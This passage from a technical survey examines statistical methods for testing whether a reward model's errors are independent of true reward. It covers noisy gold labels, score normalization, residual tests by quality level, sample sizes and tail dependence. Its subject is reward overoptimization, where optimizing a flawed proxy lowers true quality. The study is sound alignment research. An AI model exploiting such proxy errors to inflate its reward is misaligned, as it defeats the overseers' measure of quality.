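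Language models used as checkers also tend to be lenient. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) compares a rule-based checker with a language model on 500 mathematics problems. The rule-based checker rejected 52 correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, while the language model rejected 81 correct answers and accepted 168 wrong ones.

Wrongly rejecting even a small share of correct responses can distort the residuals at high scores. Suppose half of all responses are correct, and the proxy scores are normal with standard deviation 1, centred on 0 for wrong responses and 2 for correct ones. If V is also 0 for wrong responses and 2 for correct ones, the error is independent of V. If the checker then rejects 10% of the correct responses at random, 9% of all responses marked wrong are in fact correct, but the share rises to 92% among those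 that score above 3. The proxy would seem to give very high scores to wrong answers far too often, because the checker mislabelled correct answers as wrong.

Real checkers' mistakes are less random than this. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) finds that rule-based checkers wrongly reject more answers as the policy gets stronger, which complicates any comparison of errors before and after training. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) describes how to find such mistakes without human judgment by rewriting a reference answer in an equivalent form, such as 0.5 for 1/2, and testing whether the checker accepts it.

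A rule-based checker probably shares fewer errors with the proxy than a gold reward model does, because it works so differently from a neural network. They might still share some errors. For example, the checker might reject a correct answer that is formatted unusually, and the proxy might also give it a low score.

### Putting both scores on one scale

Subtracting G from U makes sense only if both use the same units. Liu and colleagues point out that comparisons determine only differences in reward, so someone has to choose a normalization. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that even adding a different constant to the scores for each prompt doesn't change any comparison probability, because annotators compare only responses to the same prompt. One point of reward is one unit of log-odds that an annotator picks a response, so the same difference in quality corresponds to fewer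 points when annotators choose less consistently. A human rating from 1 to 5 uses a different unit.

A difference in scale between U and V is enough to make the error U − V depend on V. If U = aV + W, where W is noise independent of V, the error is (a − 1)V + W. If V has variance 1 and W has variance 0.5, the correlation between the error and V is −0.58 when a = 0.5 and +0.82 when a = 2.

Dividing each score by its standard deviation does not solve the problem. If the standardized proxy and gold scores have correlation r, the proxy score minus the gold score correlates with the gold score at exactly −√((1 − r)/2), or −0.32 when r = 0.8, whatever the structure of the error. Wang and colleagues compute their residual in nearly this way, subtracting the average of the two standardized gold scores from the standardized proxy score. This suits their aim of tracking how the gap grows during training,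 but a negative correlation between this residual and the gold reward would not be evidence against independence.

A better method first subtracts from each score the average for all responses to the same prompt, separately for U and G. This centring removes the prompt constants. The method then pools the prompts and fits a straight line that predicts the centred proxy scores from the centred gold scores. If the gold reward is accurate, the slope estimates a, and the residual is the centred U minus a times the centred G.

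Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, shows how much centring within prompts and fitting a slope can matter. The paper compares GPT-5's scores for four responses to each of 5,000 prompts with existing reference scores. Differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variance in the GPT-5 scores and 81% in the reference scores. The correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.47 overall but only 0.27 after centring within prompts, with a slope of 0.18. These figures imply that subtracting the centred reference scores from the centred GPT-5 scores, without fitting a slope, would give a residual that correlates at −0.78 with the reference.

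Fitting a slope makes the residual uncorrelated with G by construction, so the residual cannot show a linear trend. This matters little if the slope is positive, because a linear trend then only changes the scale. The residual can still show curved trends and differences in spread or tails.

Centring also makes differences in error variance look smaller, because each response's error enters the prompt average and so affects the other residuals. If one of four responses has four times the error variance of the others, its residual variance after centring is only 2.6 times theirs. With 64 responses per prompt, the ratio is 3.95. Detecting uneven error variance therefore requires many responses per prompt.

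Gao and colleagues instead aligned scores by shifting each reward model's scores so that the base policy's average was 0, and rescaling the gold scores to have variance 1. They always labelled the response with the higher gold score as preferred, however small the difference, so the training labels carried no information about the gold model's confidence. To correct for this, they multiplied each proxy's scores by a constant that brought its predicted choice probabilities as close as possible to the gold model's on held-out pairs.

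These adjustments make average scores comparable, which is enough for their curves but not for a test of independence. Shifting all of a model's scores by one constant does not remove the constants that differ by prompt. Matching probabilities also predicts gold from proxy, while the test requires predicting proxy from gold. For small score differences, this matching is close to a regression of G on U, which shrinks the proxy. If U = V + X, with V of variance 1 and independent X of variance 0.5, the matching multiplies U by about 2/3, and the residual then correlates at −0.58 with the gold reward.

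Wen and colleagues use a ratio to avoid the problem of units. They divide the gain in gold reward from optimizing the proxy by the gain from optimizing the gold model with the same settings. Constants and scales cancel, but the ratio describes whole policies and doesn't measure the error on individual responses.

### False dependence from noisy gold

Even with the right scale, noise in the gold reward can make an independent error look dependent. Let G = V + η, where η is noise with mean zero, independent of both V and X. The residual is

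U − G = X − η.

A response can get a high gold score because it is good or because its η happened to be high. The residual subtracts the same η, so responses with high gold scores tend to have low residuals.

In this example, V, X and η are normal with variances 1, 0.5 and 0.25, and the error is independent of V. The residual and G have variances 0.75 and 1.25 and covariance −0.25, so their correlation is −0.25/√(0.75 × 1.25) = −0.26. The table gives the average residual for different ways of sorting the responses into fifths.

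| Responses sorted by | Lowest fifth | Second | Middle | Fourth | Top fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward V | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The gold label used in the residual | +0.31 | +0.12 | 0 | −0.12 | −0.31 |
| A separate, independent gold label | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Proxy reward U | −0.57 | −0.22 | 0 | +0.22 | +0.57 |

Sorting responses by the same gold label used to compute the residual makes the proxy appear to overrate bad responses and underrate good ones. More data would only make this false pattern more statistically significant.

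The remedy is to collect two gold labels for each response, G₁ = V + η₁ and G₂ = V + η₂, and to sort by G₁ but compute the residual as U − G₂. The covariance between them is

Cov(G₁, U − G₂) = Cov(V, X) + Cov(η₁, X) − Cov(V, η₂) − Cov(η₁, η₂).

If the last three terms are zero, only the covariance between true reward and error remains. This covariance is also zero in the example, so the false correlation disappears. Swapping the two labels and averaging the results makes fuller use of the data. The second label also corrects the scale. Noise in G lowers the fitted slope from 1 to 0.8 in the example, but Cov(U, G₂)/Cov(G₁, G₂) still gives 1.

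Each of the three terms is zero only under an assumption that can fail. Cov(η₁, X) is not zero if the gold source shares errors with the proxy. Cov(V, η₂) is not zero if the rating scale has a ceiling, because noise can then only lower the ratings of the best responses. Cov(η₁, η₂) is not zero if the two labels contain the same errors. If the noise in the two labels has a correlation of 0.5, half of the false covariance remains.

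Asking the same language model twice is a poor way to get a second label. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) tested seven models on 250 items and found strong correlations between repeated judgments of the same item in every setting.

Besides zero covariances, a test of full independence requires the noise η₂ to have the same distribution at every level of V. Otherwise, changes in the noise will look like changes in the error. Sorting by a noisy label also mixes responses of different quality, so real differences between levels appear smaller than they are.

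Correct-or-incorrect labels break these assumptions because a mistake can only lower the label of a correct answer or raise that of an incorrect one. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) gives a correction for such labels. It requires that the human labels' error rates be known and that the human's and the automated judge's mistakes be independent given the truth. Each observed frequency then mixes the frequencies for truly correct and truly incorrect answers in known proportions, and solving two equations recovers both.

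The same noise affects the interpretation of published results. For ratings on the same scale, Choi and colleagues write the covariance between proxy ratings U and gold ratings G as Var(G) + Cov(G, U − G). They tested a forecast that sets the second term to zero, which assumes that the proxy's error is uncorrelated with gold. For the summaries, with one person's ratings as the proxy, mild optimization raised the gold rating by 0.215 on average. This forecast was off by an average of 0.088, while a forecast based on the measured covariance was off by 0.031. The difference does not establish that the proxy's error depends on quality, because independent noise in the gold ratings is enough to make the second term negative.

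### Noise that looks like a shared error

When an experimenter compares several reward models with the same gold label, the label's noise, η, enters all of their residuals. This is the main measurement result in Afrin and Shihab's August 2026 paper. If J reward models have errors X₁, …, X_J, their residuals are X₁ − η, …, X_J − η. When η is independent of the errors, it adds its variance to the variance of every residual and to the covariance of every pair, so it looks like an error that all the models share. Subtracting one residual from another cancels η, so the noise does not affect differences between the models' scores.

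In the running example, two reward models with independent errors would have residuals that correlate at 0.33. Averaging many such models would bring the true error close to zero, but the variance of the measured error would never fall below 0.25. A researcher could mistake the gold label's noise for an error that all the reward models share.

Afrin and Shihab's remedy also uses two gold labels. The covariance between U − G₁ and U − G₂ equals the variance of the error X if the noise in each label is independent of X and of the noise in the other label. In their simulations, the variance estimated from one label was too high by about the variance of the noise. The two-label estimate stayed within 0.002 of the true value, 0.625, at every noise level.

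With a third label, G₃, an experimenter could group responses by G₃ and calculate this covariance within each group. This would show whether the error's spread changes with quality, without counting the gold noise. This design and the two-label sorting test both follow from the definitions, but no published study appears to have run either on a reward model.

Suitable pairs of labels are hard to find. Afrin and Shihab compared two gold models from different families. The models' scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and −0.21 on open-ended prompts. Two labels that both equal V plus independent noise cannot have a negative correlation, so at least one of the models failed as a gold label on the open-ended prompts. On GSM8K, Afrin and Shihab could use exact answer matching as one of the labels, but 80 pairs of responses were still far too few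 for their method to give a useful guaranteed limit on the error variance. They estimate that it would need about 100,000 pairs.

### Sorting by proxy reward

Every response in an experiment already has a proxy score, so it is tempting to sort by U and check whether the residual changes. This cannot test independence. The error is part of U, so the two are correlated even when X and V are independent:

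Cov(X, U) = Cov(X, V) + Var(X) = Var(X).

In the running example, the correlation between X and U is 0.58, and the proxy overrates the top fifth of responses by 0.57 on average, as the last row of the table shows. Noise in the gold label does not cause this pattern, so a better gold label would not remove it. Gao and colleagues make the same point in a footnote, where they say that independent noise is correlated with the sum of signal and noise. Finding that a reward model overrates the responses it scores highest shows only that it makes errors.

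Choosing which responses to label can introduce the same mistake. An experimenter with a limited budget might collect gold labels only for the responses with the highest proxy scores, but this selection by itself creates a correlation between error and quality. In the example, X and V are independent across all responses but have a correlation of −0.62 among the top fifth by proxy score. The experimenter should therefore label a random sample of the base policy's responses. If the experimenter needs more labels at high scores, each response must have a known, nonzero chance of selection, and the analysis must weight each labeled response by the inverse of that chance.

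## Comparing error distributions across levels of gold reward

The most direct test of independence is to group responses by gold reward and compare the distribution of residuals across groups, because independence means that this distribution is the same at every level of gold reward. The test works on any candidate pool, meaning a fixed set of responses with both proxy and gold scores.

### Building the groups

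All the responses should come from one base policy, because a reward model can behave very differently on another policy's responses. Gui and colleagues examined the eighth of programs that the reward model Eurus-RM-7B scored highest on MBPP+, a set of Python programming tasks. When Llama 3 8B had written the programs, the share of correct ones in this top eighth was 13.0 percentage points above the average for all its programs. For Claude 3 Haiku, the share was 12.7 points below its average. Pooled over four policies, the difference was only −1.4 points, which hides both patterns.

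The experimenter generates, say, 50 responses to each prompt, scores them with the proxy and the gold measure, and computes the residuals as before, by centring the scores within each prompt and fitting a line. If the gold reward is noisy, sorting the responses by gold reward requires a second gold label.

The next step is to divide the responses into fifths by gold reward. Doing this within each prompt, so that every prompt contributes ten responses to each fifth, is safer than sorting all the responses together, which can make the error seem to depend on gold reward when it doesn't. Suppose that V and X are independent within every prompt, but both have twice the standard deviation on half of the prompts. If all the responses are sorted together, the top and bottom fifths come mostly from the more variable prompts, so the error's standard deviation is about 24% larger in those fifths than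 in the middle one.

Fitting a single slope to all prompts can produce a similar pattern. If the true slope is 0.8 for half of the prompts and 1.2 for the rest, a slope of 1 fits neither half, and the misfit grows with distance from the average. If V has a standard deviation of 1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.7, the standard deviation of the residuals is 15% larger when V is two standard deviations from its average than when V is at its average. Fitting a separate slope for each prompt avoids this but requires many responses per prompt.

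Finally, the experimenter calculates the mean, the standard deviation and some upper quantiles of the residual in each fifth.

### What the groups should show

Under independence, all of these numbers are the same in every fifth, apart from sampling noise. The main departures look like this:

| Residuals from the lowest to the highest fifth | Interpretation | Effect of optimization |
|---|---|---|
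| Mean follows a curve | Proxy is not a straight-line function of gold | Harmful where the proxy falls as gold rises |
| Spread is widest in the lowest fifths | Bad responses have more variable errors | Extreme scores go increasingly to bad responses |
| Spread is widest in the highest fifths | Good responses have more variable errors | True reward rises more than under independence |
| Spread is equal, but the 99th percentile is highest in the lowest fifths | Bad responses have a heavier upper tail | Harm appears only under strong optimization |

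The fitted slope removes any straight-line trend, so the mean residuals can differ across gold levels only along a curve. A curve is harmless if U = f(V) + W, where f always increases and W is independent of V. In that case f(V) ranks responses exactly as V does, and the theorems that assume independence can be applied to f(V) instead of V. An experimenter who finds a curve can therefore fit an increasing curve instead of the line and check whether the new residuals are independent of gold reward.

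A proxy that falls as gold rises is more serious. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, analyse an extreme case in which the proxy has no noise and is simply a function of true reward, U = f(V), so the error depends entirely on V. They let U and V each be uniform between 0 and 1. The KL divergence of the optimized policy is then the same for every f, and

E[V] = ∫ f⁻¹(u) · exp(u/β) du / (β(exp(1/β) − 1)), with u running from 0 to 1.

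The exponential gives most of the weight to the highest scores. At β = 0.1, where the KL divergence is only 1.3 nats, 63% of the optimized policy's responses come from the top tenth by proxy reward. If the proxy ranks the worse half of the responses correctly but reverses the better half, the formula gives an average V that rises from 0.5 to about 0.63 and then falls back to 0.5 as β goes to zero. But Zhang and colleagues find that a proxy ranking only the top 10% correctly comes close to the best possible result at moderate KL divergence. So it makes sense to divide the best responses more finely than the rest.

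To study spread without dividing the data into groups, an experimenter can smooth the squared residuals as a function of gold reward. These residuals reflect mistakes in the fitted mean as well as noise (*Scalable Heteroskedastic Gaussian Process Models for Large Inhomogeneous Datasets*, 2026). If the experimenter fits a line where the data follow a curve, the squared residuals will be larger wherever the line misses, even if the noise has the same spread everywhere. The mean therefore has to fit well before the experimenter can trust differences in spread. The paper smooths the logarithm of the squared residual, which for normal errors averages 1.27 below the logarithm of the variance. This offset does not affect comparisons between levels of gold reward as long as the error distribution has the same shape at each level.

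The upper quantiles matter because optimization selects for large positive errors. Kwa and colleagues suggest that responses with high error may have features that people dislike, which would explain why true reward falls. If so, the upper quantiles of the residual should be highest in the lowest fifths of gold reward.

The choice of quantile also matters. For example, one group's errors might be normal and another's might follow a heavy-tailed Student's t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, both scaled to a standard deviation of 1. The 95th percentile is 1.64 for the normal errors and 1.36 for the heavy-tailed ones, so the heavy-tailed errors look safer. But the heavy-tailed errors have the higher 99th percentile (2.62 against 2.33) and 99.9th percentile (5.9 against 3.1). Comparing only the 95th percentiles would therefore misidentify the group with the more dangerous errors.

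### Formal tests

Even under independence, the groups will differ a little by chance. Several standard tests measure whether the differences are larger than chance would produce.

The Brown-Forsythe test compares spread. It replaces each residual with its absolute distance from the group's median, then uses an ordinary analysis of variance to test whether the average distance differs between groups. The older test based on the ratio of two variances is reliable only for normal errors. If the errors follow a double exponential distribution, a variance-ratio test designed for a 5% false alarm rate has a rate of about 21% in large samples. The Brown-Forsythe test's rate stays close to 5%, but the test misses differences in shape that leave the average distance unchanged.

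The k-sample Anderson-Darling test compares whole distributions. Let Fᵢ(x) be the share of residuals in group i that are at most x, let H(x) be the same share for all groups together, and let nᵢ be the size of group i. The test statistic is

Σᵢ nᵢ ∫ (Fᵢ(x) − H(x))² / [H(x)(1 − H(x))] dH(x).

The denominator is small in both tails, so differences there get more weight than in an unweighted comparison. With enough data, the test detects any difference in location, spread or shape, but it does not show which of them caused the rejection. A difference confined to the top 0.1% of residuals still has little influence on the test statistic.

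Quantile regression can compare error distributions without dividing responses into groups. It fits a line for a chosen quantile of the residual, such as the 95th percentile, as a function of gold reward. If the error is independent of gold reward, the line is flat for every quantile. A downward slope at the 95th percentile and an upward slope at the 5th mean that errors spread more widely among worse responses. A downward slope only at the highest quantiles indicates that worse responses have a heavier upper tail of errors. Extreme quantiles take more data to estimate. For normal errors, estimating the 99th percentile as precisely as the mean takes about 14 times as many responses.

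Distance covariance measures dependence of any form. For every pair of responses, the experimenter records the distance between their residuals in one table and the distance between their gold rewards in another. After subtracting the row and column averages from each table and adding back the overall average, the experimenter multiplies matching entries and takes the mean. If residuals and gold rewards both have finite averages, the population value is zero exactly when they are independent. The Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) is similar but replaces distance with a measure of similarity, usually a Gaussian function of the distance. With a suitable function, its population value is also zero only under independence.

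The experimenter can test whether either measure is larger than chance would produce by repeatedly shuffling the residuals among responses to the same prompt and recalculating the measure each time. Near-duplicate responses should be removed first, because they have almost the same gold reward and residual, which looks like dependence. Both measures can detect curved trends and uneven spread, but they are unlikely to detect dependence that affects only a few extreme responses. They also don't show the direction of the dependence, so after rejecting independence, the experimenter has to look at the groups to find it.

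Researchers in causal discovery, which tries to infer causes from observational data, already test residuals in this way. Hoyer, Janzing and colleagues (2008), in *Nonlinear causal discovery with additive noise models*, fit a curve that predicts one variable from another and use HSIC to test whether the residuals are independent of the predictor. They then repeat the test with the variables swapped. If the residuals are independent in only one direction, the researchers infer that the predictor in that direction is the cause. A test of a reward model needs only the direction from gold to proxy and can use the same software.

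### How many responses the test needs

For normal errors, the logarithm of a standard deviation estimated from n responses has a standard error of about 1/√(2n), so the difference in this logarithm between two groups of n responses has a standard error of about 1/√n. If the spread differs by 10%, the logarithms differ by log 1.1, or about 0.095. Detecting this with 80% power at the 5% level requires the difference to be about 2.8 standard errors, so each group needs (2.8/0.095)², or about 860, independent responses. The Brown-Forsythe test is slightly less efficient for normal errors and needs about 990 per group.

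The smallest difference worth detecting depends on how strongly the developer will optimize. The table extends the two-level example used earlier for uneven spread. Good responses have a true reward one unit higher than bad ones. Errors have a standard deviation of one unit on good responses and a larger one on bad responses. The last column gives the KL divergence at which true reward peaks under the KL-penalized optimum.

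| Extra spread among bad responses | Responses needed per group | KL divergence at the peak (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | about 860 | 12 |
| 20% | about 240 | 3.0 |
| 50% | about 50 | 0.5 |

If errors are normal, a 50% difference in their spread across levels of gold reward would start to lower true reward almost immediately, but an experimenter could detect it with very little data. A 10% difference starts to lower true reward only after more optimization than best-of-60,000 provides. A test of moderate size can therefore find the differences in spread that matter in practice, but detecting differences in the tails takes far more data.

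These figures are for independent responses. Several responses to the same prompt usually provide less information, because a reward model that misjudges one response often misjudges similar ones. If each prompt contributes m responses to a group and their squared residuals have correlation ρ, the required number of responses grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With m = 10 and ρ = 0.1, the factor is 1.9, so 860 responses become about 1,630. Variation that affects all of a prompt's responses equally cancels when every prompt contributes equally to every group, so ρ should be calculated only from the remaining variation.

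Wang and colleagues' candidate pool would give about 51,000 responses per fifth for a single policy. To compute confidence intervals, the experimenter should resample whole prompts, keeping each prompt's responses together, as Gui and colleagues do.

### When gold is only right or wrong

Many candidate pools record only whether an answer is correct, so there are just two groups to compare. With V = 1 for correct answers and V = 0 for incorrect ones, the model becomes U = δV + W, where δ is the difference between the two average scores. If W is independent of V, correct answers have the same distribution of scores as incorrect ones, shifted by δ. A difference in average score is therefore not evidence against independence, and the test has to compare the shapes of the two distributions.

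For each prompt with at least two correct and two incorrect answers, the experimenter groups the answers by correctness and subtracts each group's average score from the scores in that group to get residuals. This centring again makes the variances look too small, especially in small groups. If a prompt has 2 correct answers and 30 incorrect ones, the variance of the residuals falls by half for the correct answers but by only about 3% for the incorrect ones. Multiplying each residual by √(n/(n − 1)), where n is the number of answers in its group for that prompt, corrects the variances.

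The experimenter can then plot the quantiles of one set of residuals against those of the other. If the distributions differ only by a shift, the points lie close to a line with slope 1. A straight line with another slope means the spreads differ, and a curve means the shapes differ. The Brown-Forsythe and Anderson-Darling tests apply here too, but their critical values should come from resampling because the experimenter has estimated the shift from the same data.

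Another approach uses the factor by which a score changes the odds that an answer is correct, from Proposition A.8 of Gui and colleagues. This factor is Λ(u) = p₁(u)/p₀(u), where p₁ and p₀ are the densities of proxy scores among correct and incorrect answers. Under a pure shift, p₁(u) = p₀(u − δ), so the scores of incorrect answers alone determine how Λ should behave. If these scores are normal with mean 0 and variance σ², then

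log Λ(u) = δ(u − δ/2)/σ²,

which is a straight line. If the variances are σ₁² for correct answers and σ₀² for incorrect ones, log Λ also contains a term in u² with coefficient (1/σ₀² − 1/σ₁²)/2. A logistic regression that predicts correctness from u and u², with a separate constant for each prompt, estimates this coefficient. In the earlier example with error variances of 4 for bad responses and 1 for good ones, it is −0.375. The negative sign means that the chance of a correct answer eventually falls as the score rises.

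When the errors are not normal, a curve in log Λ does not by itself refute independence. A pure shift makes log Λ level off for double exponential errors, and rise and then return to zero for Student's t errors. Gui and colleagues prove that if the logarithm of the error's density is concave, as it is for normal, logistic and double exponential errors, an upward shift can never make the share of correct answers fall as the score rises. They also prove that for any other error density, some reward with two levels will produce a fall. The error is therefore not independent if correct answers score higher on average, the scores of incorrect answers have a log-concave density, and the share of correct answers within prompts still falls at high scores. This conclusion requires accurate labels, because a checker that rejects some correct answers can produce the same fall.

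If the proxy also gives only yes or no, its error can't be independent of the gold reward unless it makes no mistakes, because the error can be only 0 or −1 on a correct answer and only 0 or +1 on an incorrect one. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes such a judge by the probability q₁ that it accepts a correct answer and the probability q₀ that it rejects an incorrect one. If a share θ of the answers are correct, the judge accepts a share θq₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀). In one of the paper's examples, the accepted share overestimates accuracy when θ is below 75% and underestimates it when θ is above 75%. The judge's average error can therefore change sign as a policy improves, even though the judge stays the same.

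### Published comparisons by quality level

Several studies report how reward model error or accuracy varies with response quality. None of those described here tests independence, and their results combine any dependence with effects that would appear even if error were independent of true reward.

*VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score* (Kumar, Tayebati et al., 2026) tested three vision-language models as judges of 5,717 answers to questions about images. One person had rated each answer from 1 to 5. All three judges overrated the worst answers, often giving a score near 3 to answers rated 1, and underrated the best. Noise in the human ratings contributes to this pattern, because the study used the same rating to sort the answers and to calculate the error. The judges' error may therefore depend less on true quality than the pattern suggests.

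The contribution could be large. One judge, LLaVA-Critic-7B, had a correlation of 0.40 with the human ratings and an average error of +0.38. Suppose that its scores varied as much as the human ratings, that the relationship between the two was linear, and that the average human rating was 3.5 (a figure chosen for illustration). Answers that humans rated 1 would then get an average score of about 2.9 from the judge. Independent noise could produce all of this if it made up about 60% of the variance in both the judge's scores and the human ratings.

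*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) uses human raters as a benchmark for this effect. When one rater's level rose by 1, the other's rose by only 0.50 on average across 3,096 ordered pairs of ratings. If the two raters were equally noisy and their noise was independent, half of the variance in a single rating would be noise. A judge as noisy as one rater would have a slope above 0.50 against the final label, so this benchmark favours the judge. The paper still concludes that the automated judges compress the scale. For responses labelled 3 to 5, one judge most often predicted level 2, and Gemini most often predicted one or two levels below the label. This is better evidence of a real relationship between error and quality, although the linear part of that relationship only changes the scale and would not make optimization harmful.

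We should also expect compression from a good predictor. Suppose a reward model's score is the average true reward of all responses that look the same to it. Its error X is then uncorrelated with its score U, and since the true reward is V = U − X, the covariance between X and V is −Var(X). An error can be uncorrelated with both U and V only if it is constant. Testing whether a reward model predicts well is therefore different from testing whether its error is independent of true reward.

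In *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, Nikulkov (2026) trained a reward model so that its score partway through a response would predict its own score at the end. If the partial score were the best prediction, the final score minus the partial score would be uncorrelated with the partial score. The correlation was positive, so the partial scores were too close to the average. This method resembles a residual test for independence, but it measures error against the model's own final score instead of a gold reward.

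Zhang and colleagues used a language model to score responses against a rubric, a list of criteria for each prompt, and measured how often the scores agreed with the preferences of GPT-4.1, which they took as gold. For 1,000 prompts, Qwen3-8B generated the high-reward pairs of responses and the weaker Qwen3-8B-Base generated the low-reward pairs. With the initial rubrics, the scores agreed with gold on 40.3% of the high-reward pairs and 66.2% of the low-reward pairs. The best rubric refinement for each level raised agreement to 49.2% and 69.8%, respectively.

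The study counted ties as mistakes, and good responses may tie more often, so accuracy could fall below 50% even if the scores didn't rank good responses worse than chance. Accuracy also depends on how far apart the two responses are. With independent normal error, a reward model picks the better response with probability Φ(d/(√2·σ)), where d is the difference in true reward, σ is the error's standard deviation and Φ is the standard normal distribution function. This gives 66% when d is 0.6σ and 56% when d is 0.2σ. If the stronger model's responses are closer in quality, accuracy will fall even though the error distribution is the same. The responses at the two levels also came from different policies.

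Wen and colleagues sorted responses by gold reward and built test pairs from different ranks. They report how well the reward model's accuracy on each kind of pair predicted the result of optimization, but not the accuracy itself. For best-of-N, accuracy was most predictive on pairs of a middle-ranked and a low-ranked response. For PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that they ran without a KL penalty, it was most predictive on pairs of a high-ranked and a middle-ranked response. They attribute the difference to PPO's stronger optimization, which produces more responses with high gold reward.

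They also checked a prediction that follows from independence. If V and X are independent and normal, accuracy on random pairs determines Var(V)/(Var(V) + Var(X)), the average gain in true reward per unit of proxy reward. Wen and colleagues solved the relationship numerically, but it has a simple form:

Var(V)/(Var(V) + Var(X)) = sin²(π · (accuracy − 1/2)).

An accuracy of 75%, for example, implies a gain of 0.5. The best-of-N results included outliers from this relationship. With one reward model as gold, gold reward barely fell as optimization increased, while with another it clearly fell for nearly every proxy, even among pairs of models with similar accuracy. These results are evidence against independent normal error, but they cannot show whether independence or normality failed.

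### A precedent from survey earnings

Labour economists have compared errors with a gold measure for decades. They often use surveys of self-reported earnings, and for a long time they usually assumed that reporting errors were independent of true earnings. Bound and Krueger (1991), in *The Extent of Measurement Error in Longitudinal Earnings Data*, tested this assumption by matching answers in the US Current Population Survey to Social Security payroll tax records. The survey answers correspond to the proxy and the tax records to gold.

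The errors were negatively correlated with true earnings, so high earners tended to report too little and low earners too much. The reports were still fairly accurate overall, as true earnings accounted for 82% of the variance in men's reports and 92% in women's. Bound, Brown, Duncan and Rodgers (1994), in *Evidence on the Validity of Cross-Sectional and Longitudinal Labor Market Data*, found the same negative relationship when they compared workers' answers with a large firm's detailed records.

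Kapteyn and Ypma (2007) later questioned the gold measure in *Measurement Error and Misclassification*. They analysed Swedish data with a model that allowed for mistakes in the administrative records, such as matching a survey answer to the wrong person. Someone who reports average earnings correctly appears to underreport if matched to a high earner's record, and to overreport if matched to a low earner's. Under this model, most of the negative relationship disappeared.

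## Measuring dependence in the extremes

A reward model's error can look independent of true reward among typical responses and still depend on it strongly among the few responses that optimization selects. Best-of-64 picks a response from the top 1% of scores 47% of the time, and best-of-1,000 almost always does. But a random sample of 1,000 responses contains only about ten from that top 1%. A test that gives every response equal weight, such as distance covariance, can therefore miss the errors that determine what best-of-N returns.

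An experimenter can test for dependence in the extremes directly, by counting how often very large errors coincide with very low or very high true rewards. They can also test for it indirectly, by measuring the average true reward of the highest-scoring responses, which the dependence affects. No published study appears to have used the direct method on a reward model, but several have used the indirect one.

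### Copulas and tail dependence

How often two quantities are extreme together is a separate question from how large each one gets. A copula describes only the first. To obtain it, replace each error with its rank F_X(X), the share of responses whose error is no larger, and each true reward with its rank F_V(V). If X and V have continuous distributions, both ranks are uniform between 0 and 1, however heavy the original tails. The copula is the joint distribution of the ranks:

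C(r, s) = P(F_X(X) ≤ r, F_V(V) ≤ s).

Independence means that C(r, s) = rs for every r and s.

The usual measure of tail dependence is the probability that one quantity is in its top share 1 − r, given that the other is. *Joint modelling of the body and tail of bivariate data* (2022) writes it in terms of the copula:

χ(r) = P(F_V(V) > r | F_X(X) > r) = (1 − 2r + C(r, r))/(1 − r).

The coefficient χ is the limit of χ(r) as r approaches 1. Under independence χ(r) = 1 − r, so χ = 0.

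The converse fails, because χ can be 0 even when the two quantities are dependent. The normal copula, which describes the ranks of two jointly normal quantities, has χ = 0 at every correlation ρ below 1. Suppose the error X and the true reward V are jointly normal, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and their correlation ρ is between 0 and 1. Among responses with error x, the true reward averages ρx and has standard deviation √(1 − ρ²). To be as extreme as the error, it must exceed its average by at least (1 − ρ)x, which grows with x while the standard deviation stays fixed. The share of responses with extreme error that also have extreme true reward therefore falls toward 0 as the threshold for "extreme" rises, even though X and V remain dependent at every level. *Testing the Gaussian Copula Hypothesis for Financial Assets Dependences* uses the same copula to show that χ = 0 is weaker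 than independence in the tail.

A second coefficient, χ̄, distinguishes between cases where χ = 0. It is the limit, as r approaches 1, of

χ̄(r) = 2 log(1 − r)/log P(F_X(X) > r, F_V(V) > r) − 1.

If the joint probability falls like (1 − r)^k, then χ̄ = 2/k − 1. Under independence, k = 2 and χ̄ = 0. When χ is positive, k = 1 and χ̄ = 1. For a normal copula, χ̄ equals the correlation, as *Nonparametric estimation of extremal dependence* (2014) notes. A negative χ̄ means that joint extremes are rarer than under independence.

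Zero correlation does not rule out tail dependence either. *Statistical Modeling of Spatial Extremes* (2012) gives a formula for χ under the Student t copula, which describes the ranks of two quantities with a joint t distribution. With correlation 0 and 3 degrees of freedom, χ is 0.116. The table compares this copula with a normal copula, and all values are calculated rather than measured.

| χ(r) at the | Independence | Normal copula, correlation 0.5 | t copula, correlation 0 |
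|---|---|---|---|
| 95th percentile | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| 99th percentile | 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| 99.9th percentile | 0.001 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 99.99th percentile | 0.0001 | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| limit (χ) | 0 | 0 | 0.12 |

The two copulas are indistinguishable at the 99th percentile. If the copula is normal, an experimenter who assumes that the 13% found there persists will overestimate the frequency of joint extremes at the 99.99th percentile by a factor of more than five. *Dissecting the multivariate extremal index and tail dependence* (2017) warns about this mistake.

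### Large errors on bad, good and middling responses

Large positive errors matter most for optimization because they make a response more likely to be selected, whether its true reward is low or high. The formula for χ covers large positive errors on responses with high true reward. Replacing V with −V gives the formula for those with low true reward, P(F_V(V) < 1 − r | F_X(X) > r). Large negative errors matter less, because best-of-N rarely selects the responses that have them.

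In Majka and El-Mhamdi's example, large errors occur almost only when V is near zero, so the harmful combination has strong tail dependence, with χ = 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63. This value is the same for every tail exponent p, because changing p rescales the errors without changing their order. So χ measures the dependence separately from the weight of the error's tail, although the example mixes the two.

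Checking only these two combinations can miss dependence that matters. In the counterexample by Kwa and colleagues, the error is zero unless V is between −1 and 1. The best and worst 1% of responses have no error, so χ is 0 for both combinations, yet the dependence stops V from growing without bound. A safer check is to plot the true-reward ranks of all responses with the top 1% of errors. These ranks are uniform under independence, but in the counterexample they all fall within the middle 68%.

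### Estimating tail dependence from a candidate pool

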